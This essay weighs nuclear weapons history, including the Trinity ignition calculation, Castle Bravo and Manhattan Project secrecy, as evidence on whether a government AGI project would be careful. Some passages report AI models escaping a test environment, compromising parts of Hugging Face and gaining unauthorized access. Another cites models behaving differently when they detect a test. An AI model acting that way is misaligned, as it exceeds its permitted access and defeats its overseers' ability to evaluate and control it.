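# Nuclear weapons history as evidence on the safety culture of a government AGI project

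## How nuclear history is used in the debate over a government AGI project

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Private US companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are trying to build it, and politicians, analysts and some of the companies' own executives have asked whether the federal government should take over the work. Part of the debate is about whether a government project would be more or less careful than private labs. Participants often cite the history of nuclear weapons, the most dangerous technology the US government has built and kept under its own control. That history begins with the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime program that produced the first atomic bombs. It includes the project's calculation of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, the rules that gave each worker only the information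 needed for one task, the civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) that took over in 1947, and the weapons accidents that the journalist Eric Schlosser collected in *Command and Control* (2013).

In 2026 the idea of a state project moved from essays into politics. Early in the year OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that it might be better if the government built AGI, but that this did not look very likely on the current course, according to Wilkins in *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. On June 2 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill for a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI firms. The firms would pay in shares to a public fund, which would hold the votes and board seats that came with them. Three days later President Trump said that the government might take equity stakes in companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Lichtenberg (2026)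 reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*. Full nationalization means state ownership or direct state control of AI development. Equity stakes and defense contracts are weaker forms of state involvement, though a fund with half the votes would come close to control.

Such stakes mainly divide up money and votes. Whether the new owner would also be careful is a separate question, which engineers discuss as safety culture. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advised the International Atomic Energy Agency, brought the term into use in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. Its 1991 report, *Safety Culture*, defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organizations and individuals, that make nuclear plant safety an overriding priority and ensure that safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance".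 More loosely, the term means the shared habits and priorities that determine whether an organization takes hazards seriously enough. The 1991 report also described what an inspector could look for: leaders who give safety money and authority, and staff who question what they see, work carefully and report problems.

INSAG was writing about safety culture in nuclear power stations. The people who built the bomb never used the term, and a weapons program, unlike a power station, must make a product that is ready to explode. Applying the idea to the Manhattan Project or the Cold War arsenal therefore judges them in hindsight by a standard from a related industry.

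### The case for a state project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case in *Situational Awareness*, chapter *IV. The Project* (2024). He presents his main claim as a forecast, that some form of government AGI project will exist by 2027 or 2028. But he also thinks the government ought to be in charge, and his reasoning on that point has four steps:

1. Superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, will be a military power comparable to a weapon of mass destruction.
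2. No chief executive or company board should command such a power. The labs have weak internal controls, and their special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested".
3. Only one chain of command has proved itself fit to hold weapons of this kind: that of the US government, with its courts, its legislature and its officers who refuse illegal orders.
4. So the government should hold superintelligence too.

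The claim about the chain of command draws on nuclear history. Aschenbrenner observes that the US military could already kill almost every civilian in the country or seize power, and that old institutions and norms have kept it from doing so. That is evidence about who may use a finished weapon and whether the people who hold it will stay within the law. It has little bearing on whether the builders of a new and poorly understood device will notice what could go wrong with it.

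On safety, Aschenbrenner argues from incentives. He says labs are startups competing with one another, so some will neglect safety, and none can easily "spend some of our lead" by slowing down to solve a problem. He expects a year in which officials must decide whether to delay a training run based on ambiguous measurements, while receiving intelligence that China has stolen the current model. He thinks regulation would be too slow for this. He is "not confident that a government project would be competent" at such decisions, but he believes leaving them to startups would be closer to praying. His examples from nuclear history also reflect poorly on government competence. After Einstein's letter to Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money, and the American committee at first ignored a 1941 British report that had concluded a bomb was inevitable.

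Aschenbrenner's political forecasts have done worse so far than his technical ones. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his predictions as of May 21, 2026, found that the AI labs had not merged and Congress had not approved trillions of dollars in funding, though some of the deadlines are in 2028 or later.

### Objections, and another route to nationalization

The chain of command that Aschenbrenner recommends ends with one person, the US president, who can already order a nuclear launch alone from anywhere. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that the comparison with AI is useful here because it shows the danger of leaving enormous decisions to a single individual, whether a president or the head of an AI company. Members of Congress have proposed bills to limit the president's authority to use nuclear weapons first, most Americans say in polls that they are uncomfortable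 with this authority, and some other nuclear-armed states require more than one person to agree. A president answers to voters and courts in a way that Altman does not, but transferring control to the government would still leave decisions dependent on one person's judgment.

Gibbons finds the comparison less apt for how harm happens. A warhead kills directly, while a released model does its damage later, through users who misuse it, and nuclear weapons are never released to the public. Experience in guarding bombs would help a government lab protect its model from theft, but it would help much less with deciding when a model is safe enough for millions of people to use.

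Officials who invoke the Manhattan Project mostly seem to want speed. Gibbons cites a 2024 report to Congress by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which called for a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI, and a 2025 speech in which Energy Secretary Chris Wright spoke of "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons wants the government to have space and time to deal with the threats, which is nearly the opposite aim.

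Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's doubts in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) also center on speed. They compare one Western project with several, which differs slightly from comparing government with private development, since the state could supervise three companies or one company could absorb its rivals. A single project would have no domestic competitor to race against, but teams inside it could still race each other, and regulation might slow several companies down without a merger. A merger would also remove competitors as critics, who scrutinize one another's systems, publish safety research in order to look responsible, and have the expertise and motive to expose malpractice.

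Pooling all Western computing power might lengthen the American lead over China, leaving time for a pause, but it might also prompt China to speed up or try harder to steal the model. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that if politicians start a project to beat China, they may find it harder to stop at the crucial moment, even with a larger lead. The Manhattan Project gives this worry some support, because its founders feared a German bomb, yet the work continued after Germany surrendered. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralizing would do more harm than good, chiefly because it would concentrate power. They hold this view loosely, but are firmer that nobody should be very confident that centralizing would be good.

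In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer opposes even partial state ownership, arguing that it would stifle competition, encourage cronyism, weaken the country against its rivals and endanger free speech. He takes his historical examples from airlines and broadcasting. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter put in charge of the Civil Aeronautics Board, concluded that the airlines had captured the board so thoroughly that only abolishing it would help consumers. Thierer does not use the nuclear record or ask whether a state lab would be more careful than a private one, but his point about capture matters for safety. Kahn had written that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes to equate the public interest with the interests of the companies it relies on. A government that owned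 the lab would have even more reason to overlook its faults. The AEC, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, is an obvious place to look for this effect.

An op-ed in The Hill opposing nationalization, *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation*, calls the AEC a "cautionary tale" in a passage that OODAloop reprints. It argues that the AEC put bombs ahead of electricity, which might otherwise have become almost free. That guess about prices is very hopeful, and the complaint is about benefits the public missed rather than how safely the commission handled its bombs.

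Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, reaches Aschenbrenner's conclusion from the left. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, also calls AI a weapon of mass destruction, but argues for seizing it out of distrust of its present owners, not trust in the military. Ackerman points to a draft bill that Anthropic supports. On Ackerman's reading, regulators would block a model under the bill only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or to do $1 billion of damage. Ackerman also points to a senior Anthropic researcher who thinks there is a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, yet still works at the company. A reprint of the column with a new preface, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), treats the matter as "a sovereignty question" and proposes paying the owners nothing.

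The lever would be the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct private industry for national security. Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, an earlier piece by Ackerman, concedes the legal limits: the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel mills in 1952, and a year later Congress let the power to requisition property lapse. The same piece imagines the military in operational control of the data centers. It has nothing on whether the military would run them more safely, which leaves a gap in the plan if the companies' recklessness is a main reason for taking them over. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, have a third motive, the hope that publicly owned models could follow democratic values where the labs gave in to the market. (This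 is Nathan Sanders, a different person from the senator.)

### What a single case can show

Nuclear weapons history cannot show whether governments are more careful than companies, because it offers no company doing the same work to compare them with. The United States never let a company develop and keep its own atomic bombs, so nobody knows how careful one would have been. The Soviet, British and French programs don't fill this gap, because states ran them too.

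Scholars who use the nuclear analogy acknowledge its limits as evidence. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. Among the authors reviewed, Zaidi and Dafoe caution that inference is limited because there is only one case ("n=1") and the historical record may be biased, and the philosopher Toby Ord notes that history does not show what would have happened otherwise. Hatz sorts the literature into four areas: the early development of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. In the last area, which is the closest to safety culture, researchers draw mainly on nuclear power and other regulated industries such as aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance. They recommend an outside body with the power to audit, systems for reporting accidents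 and near misses, and a requirement that developers show in advance that certain risks stay below a set threshold.

Those recommendations assume that an independent regulator oversees the operator. A secret government project might well have no such regulator, so this literature, which Hatz finds quite optimistic, offers weaker support for a state project than its nuclear examples might suggest.

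Hatz nonetheless defends the analogy, arguing that a cautionary lesson does not require two technologies to be closely alike. The historian Adam Tooze is more suspicious. In *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization* (2026), he complains that people turn to history in uncertain times and come away with a story that ends well, for instance that the superpowers managed the nuclear arms race. Survival is also weak evidence that they managed it well, because few people would be left to write about the race if it had ended in nuclear war.

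The record can still show that some things are possible. The Manhattan Project examined whether its bomb might ignite the atmosphere, which shows that a state in a hurry can stop to check for danger. The record can also reveal mechanisms, such as the ways secrecy keeps a warning from the person who needs it, that could carry over to an AI project even though the technologies are unrelated. It cannot show how careful governments are compared with companies.

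The comparison also depends on the labs' own safety records. In July 2026 OpenAI said that its models had escaped a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases and that OpenAI had paused some of its work, but that neither was stopping. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorized access during tests, using an internet connection they had by accident. Every major lab had reported a recent incident of this kind, and according to Axios the frontier companies all used the mild word "pacing" for their response.

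The labs did fairly well by INSAG's standard in some respects. They disclosed their own failures, and OpenAI held back some of its work. But the slowdown was partial and came only after the incidents. One pause at one company doesn't show how private labs behave in general, any more than the Manhattan Project shows how governments do.

### Companies inside the government project

The distinction between government and private work is blurred, because companies and universities did much of the government's nuclear work. Under contractor operation, the government owns a plant or laboratory and a company or university runs it. The University of California operated Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb. Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide each ran a uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The chemical company DuPont designed, built and operated the plutonium-producing reactors at Hanford,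 in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar.

The B Reactor, Hanford's first, was a large block of graphite with horizontal tubes that operators filled with uranium slugs. Each fission releases neutrons, some of which split more uranium nuclei, and the chain reaction stops if other materials absorb too many neutrons. Physicists in Chicago had designed the reactor with 1,500 tubes in a roughly circular pattern. DuPont's engineers were used to chemical plants that behaved differently at full size, so they added a margin by filling in the corners of the pattern, for a total of 2,004 tubes. Several of the physicists thought this was a waste of time in the middle of a war.

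The reactor started up in late September 1944. Its power rose, held for a few hours and then sank until the chain reaction stopped. The next day the reaction resumed without any repair, then failed again. The timing gave the physicists John Wheeler and Enrico Fermi a clue to the cause. Fission produces iodine-135, which decays with a half-life of under seven hours into xenon-135, and xenon-135 absorbs neutrons more strongly than any other substance then known. As the reactor ran, xenon built up and absorbed the neutrons that the chain reaction needed. After the reactor stopped, the xenon decayed, with a half-life of about nine hours, until the reaction could begin again. Wheeler had worried earlier that some fission product might absorb neutrons in this way, but nobody had foreseen that xenon-135 would do so, or how strongly.

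Loading the extra tubes solved the problem. The added uranium gave the reactor enough spare neutrons to keep running despite the xenon, and by February 1945 it had reached its design power of 250 megawatts. It could not have come near that level with only the original 1,500 tubes, and rebuilding it would have delayed the project by months.

This success seems to owe something to both the company and the state. DuPont had the habit of leaving a margin for the unknown, and because the government covered its costs, the company lost nothing by doing so. A lab that has to raise its own money while competitors catch up has less room to do the same. DuPont's margin also guarded against building a plant that would not work, which is not quite the same as protecting the people nearby, although the same habit serves both purposes.

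The use of contractors matters for AI because few supporters of a state project expect civil servants to train the models. Aschenbrenner expects something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the labs, the cloud companies and the government. He notes in a footnote that private firms have helped make parts of nuclear weapons but have never been allowed to possess a complete one, so his plan would be "unprecedentedly privatized" by the standards of weapons of mass destruction. The labs already work for the military on a smaller scale. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, as Forever Wars noted. Many of the same researchers would probably go on training the models in such a project, and how careful it was would depend a good deal on whether the government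 was willing to pay, as it was with DuPont, for a safety margin that the experts thought unnecessary.

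## The calculation of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

DuPont's extra tubes guarded against a reactor that would not run. The physicists designing the bomb had to consider a much worse danger, that the first explosion might start a nuclear reaction in the air and kill everything on Earth. Those who studied this thought they had settled the question well before the test. People still cite the episode in arguments about AI. In a comment on an open letter of July 2026, the OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao wrote that the Manhattan Project thought it might ignite the oxygen in the atmosphere (the worry was about nitrogen) and tested its bomb anyway. Zhao feared that competition with China would push AI developers into similar gambles.

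### From Berkeley to the Trinity test

In July 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct Los Alamos, met a small group of theorists at Berkeley. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Edward Teller, Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski among them. Teller was already thinking about a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of a fission explosion would make nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, fuse and release still more energy. He wondered whether the heat could also make nuclei in the air fuse.

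In *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Horgan prints a 1991 interview in which Bethe described what happened next. Oppenheimer called igniting the atmosphere a "terrible possibility" and went to tell Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. Meanwhile, Bethe calculated how easily two nitrogen nuclei could penetrate each other and found a reaction "incredibly unlikely". Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. Later, at Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to Konopinski, who with a colleague wrote what Bethe remembered as "one or two very good papers" showing in detail why the air could not catch fire.

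The first nuclear test, Trinity, went ahead in New Mexico on July 16, 1945. Beforehand, Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. Bethe took this as a joke to relieve the tension. General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, recalled in an oral history excerpted on Slashdot that he was "a bit annoyed". That morning, Bethe instead feared that the initiator, a part he had helped design, would fail. But James Conant, Groves's technical adviser, had expected a quick flash, and when the light lasted for seconds he briefly thought the atmosphere had ignited.

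The document that most people cite, LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, is dated August 14, 1946, thirteen months after Trinity. Popular retellings often put it six months before the test. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, also treats it as a pre-test document. He quotes its call for more research and adds that the project went on to Trinity regardless. Jason Matheny, then director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made the opposite mistake in a remark that CSET reproduces, saying that the calculations showing ignition to be impossible came only after the test, and that by one account Fermi had put the probability as high as 10%. If Bethe remembered correctly, the main calculations were finished before anyone went to the desert.

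The wartime papers are not public, so outsiders cannot judge how good they were. One hint comes from a letter of October 1945, in which Teller told Fermi that a hydrogen bomb could not ignite the air, but that the risk had been greater at Trinity, when the physicists were extrapolating further from what they knew. Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, and the contrast made it look safer, so he may have exaggerated the earlier doubt.

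### The energy balance in LA-602

To determine whether air could ignite, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the rate at which heated air gains energy from the fusion of nuclei with the rate at which it loses energy through radiation from its electrons. A reaction can spread only if the gains exceed the losses in each new region of air it enters.

Air is mostly nitrogen, whose nuclei can release more energy than those of oxygen or argon. Nuclei carry positive charge and repel one another, so two of them fuse only if they collide at enormous speed, which requires enormous heat. The reaction that worried the three physicists most turns two nitrogen nuclei into magnesium and a helium nucleus, or alpha particle:

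¹⁴N + ¹⁴N → ²⁴Mg + ⁴He + 17.7 MeV

An MeV is a million electronvolts, a unit for the energy of single particles. Chemical burning releases roughly one electronvolt per atom. The energy that fusion supplies each second, per nitrogen nucleus, is

gain = ½ × n × ⟨σv⟩ × 17.7 MeV

Here n is the number of nitrogen nuclei per unit volume, v is the relative speed of two nuclei, and σ is the cross section, the effective size of the target one nucleus presents to another. The brackets mean an average over the speeds found at a given temperature, and the factor of ½ avoids counting each collision twice.

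Nobody had measured σ, the fusion cross section, for nitrogen. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" followed a policy of "exaggerating the dangers" wherever there was uncertainty, so it assumed that every sufficiently hard collision caused fusion, which gave a cross section of 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimeters). Later measurements put the true value below about 1 barn. The paper also concluded that a bomb over the ocean would not raise enough steam to add a dangerous amount of hydrogen to the air.

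On the loss side, air this hot comes apart into bare nuclei and free electrons. The nuclei pass some of their energy to the electrons, and an electron that swerves past a nucleus gives off radiation, called bremsstrahlung, German for "braking radiation". This radiation mostly escapes, because the air is transparent to it. The electrons end up cooler than the nuclei, at the temperature where they radiate energy as fast as they receive it. LA-602 then compares the two rates:

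safety factor = energy lost ÷ energy gained

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" calculates a safety factor, which is the rate at which the heated air loses energy divided by the rate at which fusion releases it. If the factor is above 1, the reaction dies out. At modest temperatures it is in the thousands, because hardly any nuclei fuse. It falls as the air gets hotter, which the paper calls disquieting, and reaches its lowest value, about 1.6, just above 10 MeV.

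No bomb could heat the air to 10 MeV, the temperature at which the margin is only 1.6. Physicists often state temperature as an energy, and one electronvolt corresponds to about 11,600 kelvin, so 10 MeV is about 116 billion kelvin. According to *Descriptions of Nuclear Explosions*, the residue of a fission bomb reaches several tens of millions of degrees, which makes 10 MeV a few thousand times hotter.

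The hot region would also have to be large. Alpha particles from the reaction travel about 57 meters through air, and they would escape a smaller region before they could heat more nitrogen. Heating just the nuclei in a sphere of that radius to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of more than a million kilograms of uranium or plutonium. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" estimates that at most 1% of a fission bomb's energy would be available for this heating. The Trinity bomb fissioned about one kilogram, so it fell short by a factor of roughly a hundred million.

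They thought a hydrogen bomb might be more dangerous in this respect, since less of its energy would turn into radiation inside the bomb. But a hot region big enough to matter would also lose energy through a form of Compton scattering, in which radiation on its way out hits fast electrons and, on average, takes energy from them. The factor of 1.6 does not include this loss, which they calculated would stop a spreading reaction within about a hundred meters.

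The report's summary calls a chain reaction in air impossible, but its last page mentions a "distant possibility" that the air could burn in some less simple way. It also warns that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred meters might do worldwide damage through ground shock and radioactivity. The report concludes that it is unreasonable to expect a reaction to spread, but that the complexity of the argument and the lack of satisfactory experimental foundations make further work "highly desirable". A fuller public analysis came in 1979, after the nuclear powers had tested hundreds of bombs. In it, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore weapons laboratory showed that neither air nor sea could sustain such a reaction. Even a bomb of 20 million megatons could ignite the oceans only if they held twenty times as much deuterium as they do.

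### Compton's three in a million

The best-known number in the story comes from a 1959 magazine feature by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton, and does not appear in LA-602. In the passage quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth were more than about three in a million, and the calculation came out "slightly less". Some later accounts misstate the figure, including Horgan's addendum to the Bethe interview and PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, which both give one in three million, about nine times smaller.

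Bethe rejected the number. When the radiation physicist Horace Dudley revived it in 1975 in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". In the 1991 interview, Bethe added that Compton had kept worrying because he had not seen Bethe's calculation or Konopinski's better one. Compton had died in 1962, so he could not respond to either statement.

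The physics supports Bethe on at least one point. An energy balance gives a ratio, and a ratio of 1.6 cannot be converted into odds of three in a million. If Compton did have such a figure, it must have expressed how much he trusted the physicists. If he set a limit before he knew the answer, that would still matter, because a manager who does so is less able to move the limit afterward. In Bethe's version, which is less flattering to the project's management, a senior official feared the end of the world for years because nobody had shown him the reassuring papers.

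### Castle Bravo

Los Alamos got a different thermonuclear calculation wrong. On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but the actual yield was 15.

The mistake concerned the fuel, a compound of lithium and deuterium. When a neutron strikes lithium-6, the nucleus splits and yields tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses very readily with deuterium. Most of the lithium in Bravo was lithium-7, which the designers treated as inert. But very fast neutrons also break up lithium-7, yielding tritium and leaving a neutron free to cause another reaction. The bomb therefore had far more usable fuel than the designers had counted on. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

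Toby Ord pairs the two cases in *The Precipice* (2020). Physicists got one of their major thermonuclear calculations right and the other wrong, Ord writes, and while this does not mean that the risk at Trinity was 50%, such a record is too poor to stake humanity's future on. With Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, Ord had earlier put the general point as a formula in *Probing the Improbable* (2010):

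P(disaster) = P(argument sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(argument flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

If a sound argument makes disaster impossible, the first term is zero and all the risk comes from the second. As an illustration, if the argument had a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and a flaw would leave a 1% chance of disaster, the total risk would be ten in a million, more than three times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton. Refining the calculation reduces this risk only if it makes a flaw less likely.

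Bethe and Ord disagree less than they seem to, because Bethe was describing a physical fact, that the air could not burn, and Ord is describing what people in 1945 had good reason to believe. Bravo is a useful comparison because its designers left out a reaction, and rechecking their arithmetic would probably not have revealed the omission. An underestimate of that size in the fusion rate would also have wiped out LA-602's margin of 1.6, but it would barely have changed the hundred-million-fold shortfall in available energy. Ord ignores this difference when he counts one calculation as right and one as wrong, since the Bravo yield prediction had no comparable room for error. However, LA-602's room for error does not prove that the papers available before Trinity had as much.

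*Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* defends the physicists against Ord, pointing out that some of the best minds of their generation did the calculations and reviewed them together, and that failing to check would have been far worse than irresponsible. That seems right about the checking, but it leaves open who should have decided that the checking was sufficient.

### The state, the scientists and the missing outsider

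Supporters of a government AGI project can take encouragement from the fact that the Manhattan Project assigned scarce talent to study a remote danger in the middle of a war. Konopinski could have been working on the bomb itself. Nobody seems to have punished Teller for raising the question, and his superiors took it seriously enough to report it to their own superiors.

However, the same few people raised the danger, analyzed it and accepted the answer. Because of wartime secrecy, no outsider could see the calculation or veto the test. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that he found no evidence that the physicists ever told the civilian leadership about the question.

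Early in 1946, as the military prepared to explode a bomb underwater at Bikini, an outsider, the Nobel physicist Percy Bridgman, wrote to Bethe that the case for running "even the slightest risk" of such a catastrophe looked weak. Bridgman's field was high pressures, not nuclear physics, and his letter mostly expressed a fear that the public would turn against science if scientists looked careless. The laboratory passed the letter to Groves. Bethe published a short answer that March, but LA-602 is dated three weeks after the underwater test in July. It is not known whether Bridgman's letter prompted the report.

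The state may not deserve much of the credit. No regulation required the calculation, and there is no sign that Groves or anyone in Washington ordered it. Teller thought of the problem and Bethe worked on it. Something similar happened in Germany. According to the memoir of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, quoted in Inside Science, Werner Heisenberg could not say with certainty that a chain reaction would stay under control, and Hitler was not pleased that the Earth might become a glowing star. Physicists under two very different governments raised the same kind of question, so their training probably explains it better than public ownership does. The American state contributed by funding the work and not interfering. A company could do the same, and AI companies employ many people who worry about catastrophe.

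### Whether anyone could calculate a bound for AI

The MIT physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to make a similar calculation before they release a superintelligent system. Tegmark said it was not enough for companies to feel good about a system. In 2025 Tegmark and three students proposed that developers calculate a "Compton constant", named after a threshold attributed to Compton, though Compton never set it if Bethe was right. Tegmark, quoted in PC Gamer, defined the constant as "the probability that we will lose control over it". Tegmark's estimate for a highly advanced AI was about 90%.

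A bigger difficulty is that AI has nothing like the physics behind LA-602. Konopinski's group had measured or well-understood laws for how charged nuclei repel each other and how electrons radiate. Where they lacked a number, they knew which values were more dangerous and could assume one of those. Researchers have no comparable equation for an AI system's goals, and no agreed quantities to compare in the way LA-602 compared energy gained with energy lost. A figure such as 90% therefore depends heavily on the assumptions behind it.

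Researchers' estimates of the risk from AI are mostly judgments. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that in September 2026 AI researchers publicly acknowledged a non-zero chance that AI kills off humanity within a decade, and that Anthropic's Jacob Coxon wrote that "no other human activity poses this level of danger". Ackerman cites the Anthropic researcher's estimate of more than 10%, which is over thirty thousand times the limit in Buck's article. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, but anyone who believes the estimate can hardly use Trinity as a precedent for going ahead.

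AI companies rely on tests instead of a bound. Häggström describes the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which rated models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and weapons and set in advance what the company could do at each level of risk. Buck reported that Compton similarly fixed a rule beforehand. But Häggström argues that no finite set of tests covers every situation a released model will meet, and that a capable model may behave differently when it detects a test. The ignition calculation did not have this second problem, because nitrogen nuclei collide in the same way whether or not anyone is measuring them.

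The physicists also sought an answer that would hold at any temperature, and so for later bombs as well as the first. AI developers, by contrast, face the decision again with each new model. Häggström illustrates this with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter", the greatest chance of extinction a person would accept in return for AI's benefits, which Aaronson puts at 2%. If every release carried that risk, extinction would become more likely than survival after about 35 releases.

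In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) warns against using the Manhattan Project as a map for new technologies, since they are not weapons and the world is not on the brink of total war. The institutional lesson may apply to AGI better than the physics does. Tegmark hopes that several companies will agree on a method and use it to calculate the risk from AI, so that their results create political pressure for common rules. A single secret government project would produce only one estimate, made by people working for those who wanted to proceed.

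## Secrecy and civilian control, from the Manhattan Project to the Atomic Energy Commission

The secrecy that kept outsiders from checking the ignition calculation also divided the project's own staff. In March 1942 President Roosevelt approved the bomb program in a short note that required "absolute secrecy". *Documents from Restricted Data*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein, reports that officials came to read this as an order to hide even the existence of a secret project. General Groves relied mainly on compartmentalization, which meant telling workers only what they needed to know. According to the Nuclear Museum, workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission.

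Los Alamos was a partial exception. Groves had planned to put its scientists in uniform but backed down when many of the people Oppenheimer was trying to recruit objected. Oppenheimer wanted free discussion inside the fence and accepted tight controls on what left it. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, by June 1943 he let anyone see a document that would help them work better, and nobody regulated conversation. A weekly colloquium let scientists from different groups discuss the whole bomb. After Groves complained about the colloquium, the two men agreed that scientists could attend but technicians could not. Groves still banned discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at Oak Ridge and Chicago, although Los Alamos needed both.

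One group at Los Alamos shows how the rule could slow work. Young Army recruits ran the punched-card machines that calculated the energy of the explosion, and nobody had told them what the numbers meant. The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Los Alamos From Below*, recalled that they had finished three problems in the nine months before he took over. Oppenheimer got special permission for Feynman to explain the work, and the group then finished nine problems in three months, working nights and inventing their own shortcuts. Openness probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, since Feynman had replaced a manager who was neglecting the group, and his team also learned to run several problems through the machines at once.

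### Feynman at Oak Ridge

The same rule put lives at risk at Oak Ridge, where plants separated the uranium-235 needed for the bomb from the much more common uranium-238. Senior staff knew that they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and the workers under them did not even know that they were separating uranium. The plants' measurements of uranium-235 in samples kept coming out wrong, so the Los Alamos physicist Emilio Segrè asked to visit and find out why. The Army at first refused, because its policy was to keep Los Alamos's information at Los Alamos. When Segrè finally walked through the plant, he saw workers wheeling a large bottle of uranium nitrate dissolved in water. He asked whether they would handle it that way once the uranium was purified. They said they would, and had no idea that it could explode until Segrè asked about it.

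The Army had considered this danger but knew only part of the physics. It knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and that the plant would never hold that much in one place. But that figure was for metal, in which neutrons move fast. The hydrogen in water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons are far more likely to split uranium-235, so a chain reaction in a solution needs much less of it. Feynman remembered the difference as a factor of a hundred. Later measurements put the minimum in water at about 0.8 kilograms, compared with roughly 50 for a bare metal sphere. The radiation from a chain reaction in a tank could kill people nearby, though the reaction would not destroy a city.

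Oppenheimer told Segrè to note every place in the Oak Ridge plant where uranium was supposed to collect. Two groups at Los Alamos calculated the safe amounts, Robert Christy's for solutions and Feynman's for dry powder in boxes. Christy caught pneumonia, so Feynman took both sets of numbers to Oak Ridge. He found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed the boxes stacked in one room but not those on the other side of the wall, and neutrons pass through walls. The problems were easy to fix by adding cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and keeping the boxes farther apart.

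The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give the staff these rules without the reasons. Feynman replied that people could not obey the rules unless they understood how it all worked. He then said that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were fully informed, a threat Oppenheimer had suggested for a slightly different purpose. The colonel went to the window, thought for five minutes and agreed.

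Once Oak Ridge's engineers knew about neutrons, they set up groups to make their own calculations and designed the next plant so that no single stuck valve could let uranium build up. A few months later they showed Feynman the blueprints. He did not recognize one of the symbols and thought it might be a window, so he pointed to it and asked what would happen if that valve got stuck. The engineers traced the pipes and found a flaw there.

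Feynman told this story decades later, and for laughs, so he may have embellished some details, but the basic problem is easy to believe. Safety culture depends on staff who question what they see, and the people at Oak Ridge could not question a hazard they had never heard of. They found out because their poor measurements brought in a visitor who knew more. The same could happen in an AGI project if only a small cleared team knew which of a model's behaviors were dangerous, while other engineers ran it every day.

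### Whether secrecy kept the secret

Groves's defenders could argue that such risks were necessary to keep the bomb from other countries. Germany and Japan learned nothing important, but the Soviet Union learned a great deal. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet agents detailed information on the bomb's design. Theodore Hall, the laboratory's youngest scientist, supplied data on implosion, the method of squeezing plutonium with explosives. Neither knew the other was a spy, so the Soviets could use Hall's material to check Fuchs's. A third spy, David Greenglass, was an Army machinist. *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* counts at least three successful spies at Los Alamos. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

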